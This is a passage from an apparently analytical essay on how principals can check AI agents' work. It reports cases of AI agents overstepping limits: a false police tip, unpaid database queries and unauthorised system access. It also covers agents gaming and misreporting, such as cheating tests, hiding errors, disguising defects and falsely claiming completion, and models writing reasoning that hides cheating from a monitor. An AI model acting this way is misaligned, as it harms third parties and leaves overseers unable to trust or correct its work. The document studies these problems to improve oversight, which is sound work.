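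Saunders acknowledges that the proposal works only if the overseer can name a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment, and if the AI correctly understands how the penalty works. The library is such a set, but nobody has a complete list of ways to hide a message. The AI would also have to respond to a penalty it might never receive in training, which seems a lot to rely on.

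### Twenty analyses and one finding

The same problem can arise without anything as unusual as a hidden encrypted message. Suppose the owner runs a video advert in twenty Polish cities and asks the agent whether it sold more lights. The advert had no effect in any of them. The agent tests each city separately at the usual 5% level, so each test has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false finding.

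The agent finds one in Kraków and reports only that. An agent that had planned from the start to test only Kraków, and got the same figures, could have written an identical report. Every sentence in the report is true, and a statistician who redid the calculation from the Kraków data would get the same result.

The two reports deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose the owner initially thought the advert had a 20% chance of working, and that a working advert would pass the test in any one city 80% of the time. If the agent tested only Kraków, a positive result is 16 times as likely if the advert works (80%) as if it doesn't (5%), so her estimate rises from 20% to 80%. If the agent tested all twenty cities and reported a success, her estimate rises only to 28%, because a useless advert would also produce at least one success 64% of the time, which makes the result only about 1.6 times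 as likely if the advert works.

If she knew about the other nineteen tests, she could demand stronger evidence from each test. If she accepted only results that noise would produce 0.25% of the time, a twentieth of the usual 5%, the chance of any false finding across all twenty tests would fall back to about 5%. But the number of tests is a fact about the process, and the report leaves it out.

The agent may have misled her without meaning to. It might have tried several ways of handling the data, treated the dull results as mistakes in its code, and stopped when something interesting came out. Human researchers do this too, but an agent can run twenty analyses in a few minutes.

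### What the agent did along the way

The finished work may also contain no sign of what the agent did to anyone else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic sorted the actions into four categories: using software flaws to run commands on servers, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shortening services to get past limits on Claude's own page-fetching tool.

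In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July, Claude reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide. The page didn't describe a suspect, but Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

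Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had known nothing about it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

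A careful reviewer might have noticed that the tip referred to a description that didn't exist, but only if the finished work included the tip's text. If it recorded only that Claude had completed a task on a web page, the reviewer would have seen no sign of a problem. In either case, the false tip had reached the police website before there was any finished work to review.

Finished work can be correct even when an AI broke rules to produce it. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. The figures it obtained were presumably the same ones the agency would have sold, so the researcher could have checked every number against the official data without discovering that the fee was unpaid. *Door’s Locked, Try the Window* reports that coding agents' bug fixes were often logically correct even though the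 agents had got around file permissions to apply them.

Anthropic considers these behaviours significantly less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier, and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. It thinks Claude wrote the tip only as example content, and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. That seems plausible, but a detective reading the tip could not have known this.

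According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, Anthropic also thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, though people give AI systems ambiguous tasks every day. People who commission work therefore have a reason to state which actions are off limits as well as what the result should be. However, a list of forbidden actions can easily be incomplete, as the police case illustrates.

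### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An AI may also learn from what its evaluators can't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this for training in which people say which of two AI runs they prefer. Earlier theory assumed that these people see everything that happens. Lang and colleagues instead assumed that they see only some of it and judge each run by what they believe happened.

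Lang and colleagues' simplest example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator values a working installation at 1 and a failed one at −1. When the log contains no errors, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so the run looks worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If the installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the apparent value rises from −1 to 0.6, while the true value is still −1. They call this deceptive inflation.

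They also describe the reverse problem, which they call overjustification. A successful installation with a short, clean log is worth 1 but looks worth only 0.6, because the evaluator can't rule out a hidden error. Suppose the assistant can remove all doubt with a very long log, which wastes the evaluator's time and so reduces the run's value by 0.2. To raise the run's apparent value from 0.6 to 0.8, the assistant has lowered its real value from 1 to 0.8.

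Lang and colleagues proved that if an AI maximises how good its runs look and gets worse true results than it could have, it must be doing at least one of these two things compared with the best possible behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and that the evaluator doesn't know how the AI chooses its actions. An evaluator who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly could give correct feedback without watching at all. Nobody knows a real AI system that well, but partial knowledge of how a worker behaves presumably helps in the same way.

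A developer who knows what the evaluators believe can try to correct for what they miss. Lang and colleagues found that this sometimes recovers all the information needed to tell good runs from bad ones. In other cases, two different sets of preferences would produce identical feedback, so the developer cannot determine which set the evaluators hold, however much feedback they give.

In 2024, researchers anticipated that evaluators would, by default, not see everything an assistant did. This is now ordinary because agents work unwatched for hours. Anthropic has since published case studies of AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Hiding an error message is a minor example of the same behaviour.

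### Asking for more than the finished work

The owner could also require the agent's sources, a log of what it did, its failed attempts and a justification for its choices. This adds a record of the process to the output, so she reviews part of the process too, though still only after the work is over. The same-output argument then applies to the larger package. Two processes that produce the same report might produce different logs, but if the logs are also the same, she still can't tell the processes apart.

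Sources are the easiest to ask for and check, because they are certificates for what the agent claims to have found. A justification can also be a certificate when a short proof exists, as with the rest of the Sudoku. Without one, the agent is likely to give the arguments for its work and leave out those against it.

A list of failed attempts would solve the problem with the Kraków finding, but the owner has no proof that the list is complete. She could ask the agent to send her its plan for the test before it sees any sales figures. This works as long as she receives only one plan. An agent that can file twenty plans where she never looks can later show her whichever one fits the results.

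A complete log would show the other nineteen tests, the submitted form and the unpaid query. Since agents sometimes alter records, something outside the agent's control should write the log. Even then, somebody has to look in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

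Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online. In August 2026, while gathering material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, in which Claude also had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

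The logs contained the evidence, and without them Anthropic might never have found the fourth incident. But nobody noticed it for about seven months. Most principals have far fewer transcripts to search and far less help. A log may also not explain why the agent acted as it did. Arbital considers letting the overseer see the worker's thought processes too, but objects that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the worker's mind is built.

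If a property has no certificate, the principal can refuse work that depends on it or change the task so that a certificate exists. For the prize draw, the owner could number the entrants and announce in advance a formula that will pick the winner from next Saturday's national lottery numbers. Anyone can then check the result. Arbital mentions provable randomness as a possible fix for the string that must not come from a short input, but describes it as unlikely to extend to very different problems. For the cat picture, the owner could overwrite the last digit of every colour value. This destroys any message hidden there, even if she can't detect it, but not one hidden more cleverly.

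Anthropic took this approach after the October cases, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An agent with no connection can't send a tip to the police, so nobody has to check whether it did. But it also can't do any task that needs the live web. Similarly, a strict rule against anything that can't be certified would make the owner refuse a lot of good work, including all original art.

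She can also reproduce part of the work. Rerunning the agent's code on the Kraków data would only give the same answer, so she needs new data. If she repeats the advert there and tests it on fresh sales, a false finding has only a 5% chance of surviving, and a success would raise the probability that the finding is true from 28% to about 86%. But reproduction tests whether a result is right, not how the agent got it. If the researcher had bought the state agency's data and repeated the statistics, every figure would presumably have matched.

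## Errors that survive because they look right, and help from AI reviewers

Reviewers miss many errors that are visible in the finished work. If the worker learns from reviewers' verdicts, these errors become a growing share of those that remain, because verdicts can only discourage mistakes that reviewers notice.

### How training on approval changes the errors

Of every 100 analyses that the bicycle-light company receives, 20 are defective. Suppose 12 have obvious defects, such as a column of figures that doesn't add up, and 8 have subtle ones, such as a growth rate that is for bicycles rather than lights. The careful reviewer rejects 90% of the obvious cases and 15% of the subtle ones. That comes to 12 of the 20, the same 60% as before.

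The agent's developer now trains it on these verdicts, so the kinds of analysis that get approved become more common. Analyses with an obvious defect pass only 10% of the time, so training makes them rare. Those with a subtle defect pass 85% of the time and sound ones 90%, so training hardly favours sound analyses over subtly flawed ones.

| | Before training | Training removes 10 obvious defects | Training corrects 6 obvious defects and disguises 6 |
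|---|---|---|---|
| Sound analyses | 80 | 90 | 86 |
| Obvious defects | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Subtle defects | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Share the reviewer approves | 80% | 88% | 89% |
| Defective share of approved work | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| What review adds per analysis | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0 |

If training removes most of the obvious defects and leaves the subtle ones, the agent produces half as many defective analyses. The detection rate also halves, although the reviewer works as before. The owner is better off than she was. But with the earlier payoffs (a gain of 1 from using a sound analysis and a loss of 4 from using a defective one), careful review now adds only 0.03 per analysis, as little as the hurried review did. If she knows that the agent has improved but still assumes that her reviewer catches 60% of defects, she will expect about 5% of the approved work to be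 defective, when the true share is 8%.

Training can also disguise defects. Turning an obvious defect into a subtle one raises the chance of approval by 75 percentage points, and correcting it adds only 5 more. If disguising defects is easier to learn than correcting them, the approved work can get worse. In the last column, 13% of approved work is defective, up from 10%, even though the agent makes fewer errors overall. Someone who tracked only the approval rate would think the agent had improved.

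A principal can cause the same selection without training anything. If she tries several agents and keeps the one whose work she rejects least often, she may get the one that makes the fewest errors or the one whose errors she is worst at spotting.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes errors harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's ratings of a model's outputs, trains a second model to predict those ratings, and then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. One model in the study answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run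 on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements.

Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators caught a much smaller share of the errors.

| Task | What training rewarded | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
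| Questions | Predicted ratings from a general chatbot site | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

These rates cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so training can't have caused the fall by removing the obvious errors. The wrong outputs had become more convincing, as in the "disguises" column above. The question-answering model learned to back wrong answers with invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on tests. In one example, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easier to find.

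The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward had caused the problem.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. The models were small even for 2024, and many real reviewers have more than ten minutes. The programming reward was an automatic stand-in for human approval, chosen because evaluators tended to write two or three simple tests.

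Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance in their study. This fits Ghanem's worry that measuring reviewers on planted defects may be a poor guide to how well they catch a worker's own.

Later work suggests that something similar can happen to the reasoning that models write down as they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading this reasoning. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. Vaid also cites a 2026 finding by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues that concealment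 can arise even when training penalises only the final actions. A principal who asks for the agent's reasoning along with its work therefore can't assume the reasoning is candid just because it was never rewarded or penalised in training.

### Why AI research may be harder to check than human research

Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute apply the selection argument to a case with very high stakes. They consider a plan to have AI agents research alignment, meaning how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The research would lead to an overall safety assessment that estimates how likely it is that the next, more capable AI is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, people could end up with a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

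Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch. The first is optimisation pressure. Researchers write for approval too, but developers optimise AI work for it much more directly, so the AI's errors should be concentrated among those that reviewers miss.

An AI may also make alien mistakes, ones that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to check for them. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called scheming_test.py, and the file name would reveal the test's purpose to the AI taking it. This reason seems weaker than the first, because an alien mistake may also be obvious. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that a person wouldn't notice, and reviewers would have trouble checking for such leaks.

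Their third reason is that agents that share training data and internal weights are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten research papers is twice as likely to reach a favourable result if a new AI is safe than if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds that the AI is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten rely on the same assumption and would fail together, they multiply the odds by only 2. Someone who treated these papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper were correct about its own uncertainty.

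Agents make this worse by producing far more papers than people can read, with more hidden connections between them. Some arguments may also depend on concepts that people can't follow at all. A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if people couldn't follow it, but nobody has a similar checker for the claim that an AI is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers as evidence that models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had completed the task. The rates on ordinary work are presumably lower, because an agent can honestly complete most ordinary tasks, while on an impossible one its only honest option is to admit failure. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many such errors are still fairly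 easy to catch.

Agents can also overstate their success on tasks that are possible. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

### Can experiments and proofs solve the problem?

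Carlsmith gave the most hopeful answer to Bowkis and colleagues' argument a year before they published it. He argued that people can evaluate alignment research well when it produces empirical feedback or when formal methods can check it. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He accepts that they are worse at judging more conceptual work, which they check mainly by thinking about it. He proposes automating the empirical research first, then using the automated labour to improve the methods for evaluating everything else.

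Bowkis and colleagues answer that alignment lacks safe feedback. In most fields, an error that gets past reviewers shows up later, when an experiment fails or a product breaks. But nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. Researchers have to test weaker models or artificial situations, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful AI in real use. That judgement may be hard to check even when the experiment is easy to check. If an assessment is too optimistic, people may deploy the AI before they discover the mistake.

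Carlsmith also considers the conceptual part harder, so the two sides agree on more than this suggests. They disagree mainly about how far good experiments can reduce the need for judgement. Bowkis and colleagues seem right that an experiment on one AI can't by itself settle how a more capable one will behave. But the experiments may still help people judge better, as Carlsmith is relying on them to do.

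Feedback on most commissioned work is imperfect but available, for instance from a trial order. The argument from unsafe feedback applies to the owner only if she is about to do something she can't undo.

### A rejected cheat can still spread

A verdict on one agent's work can also affect other agents. Vaid tested this with programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code for particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

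Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted if they passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Agents can copy a cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats then appeared in the record with the reviewer's verdicts, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) cheated as well.

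Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying it. Any cheat, accepted or not, also shows agents a method that works. When the record added that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

The timing of warnings mattered too. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect had gone.

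Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Honest agents also had no way to pass the tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In ordinary work, where honest agents can succeed, cheating would probably spread more slowly.

Vaid recommends that a principal who uses several agents mark work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected work from shared files might also help, but Vaid didn't test this.

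### Critique and debate

A principal could use other AI systems to look for the errors that people miss. In critique, an AI reviewer lists possible defects in a piece of work, and a person or another system decides what to do about them. Critique is one answer to Arbital's question of how an overseer can get the arguments against a piece of work. The overseer then only has to confirm each defect.

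In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and each attacks the weakest point in the other's case. One might tell the owner that the Polish forecast is sound, and the other that its growth rate is for bicycles. The first then shows its source, and she can settle the dispute by reading one page instead of checking forty. The hope is that a false claim must eventually rest on some step the judge can see is wrong.

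Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, also co-wrote the Bowkis paper, which is cautious about debate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting up a fuzzy question can produce smaller questions that still need judgement, such as how much one can learn about Polish sales from Czech ones. Splitting the question is still useful if the smaller ones are easier. They also think debate suits conclusions that follow from a chain of deductions, but has no good way yet to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.

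### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

The best evidence on AI reviewers comes from software, where projects keep records of bugs that people later confirmed and fixed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used such records to build a test of 1,000 open-source pull requests, each containing a real bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people had found the other half only afterwards. The AI reviewers weren't told there was a bug.

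Claude Opus 5 was the best reviewer. It identified the bug in one of its five most important comments 71.9% of the time, at about $3 per review. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its catches and theirs combined cover 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for the human reviewers alone.

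AI reviewers can catch many errors that people miss, though those errors are harder for them to catch too. If Opus 5 had been equally good at catching both kinds, the combined figure would have been 86%. The true share of bugs caught may also be lower, because the test can't include bugs that nobody has found. Detection fell by up to 25.5 percentage points in two large private code collections at one company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project.

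Across six leading models, AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes the author's explanation misled them. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both matched the intended behavior, even though the code did not.

In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested on 179 pull requests, but about 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful. Human comments are a poor standard for judging an AI reviewer, because they include minor preferences and omit whatever the reviewers overlooked. The low overlap may therefore help anyone who can use both kinds of review, if they have time to sort through the other 60% of ChatGPT's extra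 issues.

### Naming a defect and passing it anyway

A reviewer whose verdict decides what happens next has to do more than find defects. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

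The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. More effort improved the results, and Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, catching 55% of the wrong changes and rejecting 6% of the correct ones. Its approval roughly doubles the odds that a change is correct, slightly less than the careful reviewer's approval does. If one in six changes is wrong before review, about 9% of the changes it approves are wrong.

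In 290 of the 495 reviews of wrong changes, the reviewer approved the change. In 111 of those 290, the reviewer identified the defect that made the change wrong in its comments, and in another 64 it identified part of the defect. A principal who read only the verdict would miss these comments. Counting all 111 as rejections would have raised the overall detection rate from 41% to 64%, but rejecting work for every such comment would presumably have stopped more correct changes too.

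The reviewers may have been right to let some of these defects pass. An AI model that checked the labels judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the strict test checked for. It rated the requirement as clear for only six, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and no person checked these judgements. But approving a change despite a known defect means deciding how much the defect matters, and the principal may want to decide that herself. She can ask the reviewer to list the defects and how each would affect her, without giving a verdict.

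### When a person relies on the AI's review

The 82.1% figure for people and Opus 5 together assumes that the people review as carefully as they would alone. An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code alone, starting from a review by GPT-4, or starting from one that the researchers had written to cover every major problem and passed off as the AI's.

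The developers adopted 89% of the issues the AI raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it had pointed to. Yang and colleagues report that with the AI's help, developers found more of the minor issues but no more of the severe ones, saved no time, and were no more confident. The AI's comments seem to have drawn attention away from the rest of the code.

GPT-4 was a much weaker reviewer than the best models of 2026, and a newer model might have pointed out the severe defects. But a person who stopped looking for defects because they had the AI's review would still miss any that the AI missed. A simple precaution is for the person to write down their own findings before opening the AI's review, which also gives the principal two reviews to compare.

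AI reviewers may also favour their own work. Shen and colleagues note this bias in earlier research on AI models as judges. AI models' work can have many faults that a fair judge would criticise. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and the two leading models scored 65% on average. If the owner had one analysis from an agent and one from a consultant, she shouldn't let the agent's model choose between them.

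### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer seems an obvious remedy. If two reviewers each catch 60% of defects and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%, because only 16% (0.4 × 0.4) get past both.

But reviewers tend to find the same defects hard. If both catch 90% of obvious defects and 15% of subtle ones, like the careful reviewer, the pair misses about 0.1 obvious defects out of 12 and about 5.8 subtle ones out of 8 (0.85 × 0.85 × 8). Together they catch 14.1 of the 20 defects, or about 71%. The table shows the results for more reviewers if all of them must approve.

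| Number of reviewers | Misses are independent | Both kinds of defect, before training | Both kinds of defect, after training removes 10 obvious ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 71% | 42% |
| 3 | 94% | 75% | 51% |
| 5 | 99% | 82% | 65% |

In this example, the two reviewers never influence each other. They miss some of the same defects only because both find subtle defects hard to catch. After training, most of the remaining defects are subtle, and even five reviewers catch fewer of them than two caught before. Each extra reviewer also rejects some sound work.

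In the study by Shen and colleagues, two AI reviewers tended to miss the same errors. Of the 55 wrong changes, Opus at medium effort rejected 29, and Haiku, a smaller Claude model, rejected 27 at high effort. Both rejected the same 22, so together they caught 34. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 42. Asking the same reviewer again may help even less, since Opus never changed its verdict when it reviewed 20 of the changes a second time.

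Yang and colleagues found a similar limit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One review caught 57.3% of the bugs, and merging three separate reviews raised this to 60.8%. If the three reviews had missed bugs independently of one another and the merging had lost nothing, they would have caught about 92%. Part of the gap may exist because the AI that merged the reviews could report only its five most important comments. Merging reviews from three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, did no better, catching 59.8%.

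Reviewers based on the same model as the worker don't always share its weaknesses. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats even though it was the same OpenAI model as the agents, a third of which went on to cheat. Such a reviewer is probably much less useful when the worker has made an honest mistake, such as misunderstanding what a Polish statistic measures.

Changing what the reviewer does may help more than adding another reviewer. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to report its findings more comprehensively, a single review caught 62.7% of the bugs for about $1.60. Five ordinary reviews merged together caught 62% and cost almost $10.

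## What reviewers catch and miss in practice

Human reviewers missed most serious errors long before AI wrote any of the work. Medical researchers have tested this by sending papers with planted errors to peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise a journal on whether to publish.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

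*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each received three papers with nine major errors apiece. On the first paper, they found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%. Some reviewers then received training, but it had little effect, and the average across all reviewers rose only to 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. The error they caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with under 40% of the others.

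Those papers were unusually easy to reject because they had so many errors. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of catching each error would find at least one of nine about 95% of the time, but would catch the only error in an otherwise sound paper just 29% of the time. The market analysis that gives the growth rate for bicycles instead of lights is more like the paper with one error.

Peer reviewers often skip even simple checks. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute, so presumably the reviewers didn't try. A well-paid reviewer with an agent's log should do better than peer reviewers, who usually work unpaid and can't see the raw data.

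Any judgement about human review of AI work should start from the share of errors that human reviewers catch, because losing a check that caught a quarter of the errors matters less than losing one that caught nearly all of them.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of review under pressure comes from an anonymous, mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026.

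Output per active developer roughly doubled, and the number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
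| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A reviewer approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewer examined it | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers seem to have commented about as much as before and handled the extra work by approving it. The share of pull requests with a written comment fell to 21%, but the total was 3.1 times larger, so the number with a written comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32% of the larger total.

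A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so a silent approval isn't always a rubber stamp. Nobody planted defects at this company to test its reviewers, so the share of defects they caught before and after is unknown.

The slowest tenth of the company's pull requests took longer and longer in 2025, and then the delay shrank. The company reduced it mainly by sending fewer pull requests through reviews with written comments. Among those that did receive a written comment, the slowest tenth still took over 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

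### Did quality fall?

If weaker review let more bad code through, developers should have to undo and repair more of it. He and colleagues looked for this and mostly didn't find it. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

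He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company may have put the AI label on safer changes, and a fast-growing total number of changes lowers the share that are reverts. Neither measure records outages, unnoticed defects, or code that works but is hard to maintain. Without records of which files each change touched, the researchers couldn't trace a bug fix to the change that caused the bug.

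The researchers also have a less reassuring estimate, that developers' bug fixes rose 2.6 times as they used more AI, compared with 2.1 times for new features and 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers can't say whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. Developers with a fast coding agent might have cleared a backlog.

The flat revert rate has at least two favourable explanations. AI reviewers may now be catching the bugs that people used to catch, which is plausible given how many the best ones find. Or the human comments may not have been stopping many serious defects, as the peer-review experiments would suggest. Either way, engineers could end up knowing less about their own software, because they also learn about it by reviewing it, and the revert rate doesn't measure that loss.

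When people at the company did review AI work, they seem to have looked at it at least as closely as at other work. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, changes with the AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision.

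### Review on open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,135 public software repositories belonging to 224 organisations with notable AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use still received a human review, the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for pull requests without detectable AI use and 36% for those with it. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If the amount of reviewed code grew as fast, reviewers were writing slightly more comments in total, but spreading them over almost three times as much code.

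AI can be wordy, so a line of code from 2026 may contain less to comment on than a line from 2024. The comparison between AI and human work is also imprecise, because Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests, and some of the "non-AI" work was surely written with AI too.

Human review declined most clearly for 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, each merging at least 300 in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but fewer than 30% later. Among repositories that were active throughout, the later figure was around 40%. Only 3% to 7% of the bulk pull requests received any comment on a specific line, compared with 20% to 26% of everyone else's.

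### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI work than with human work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries and asked them the same questions about both kinds of work. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
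| Usually block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
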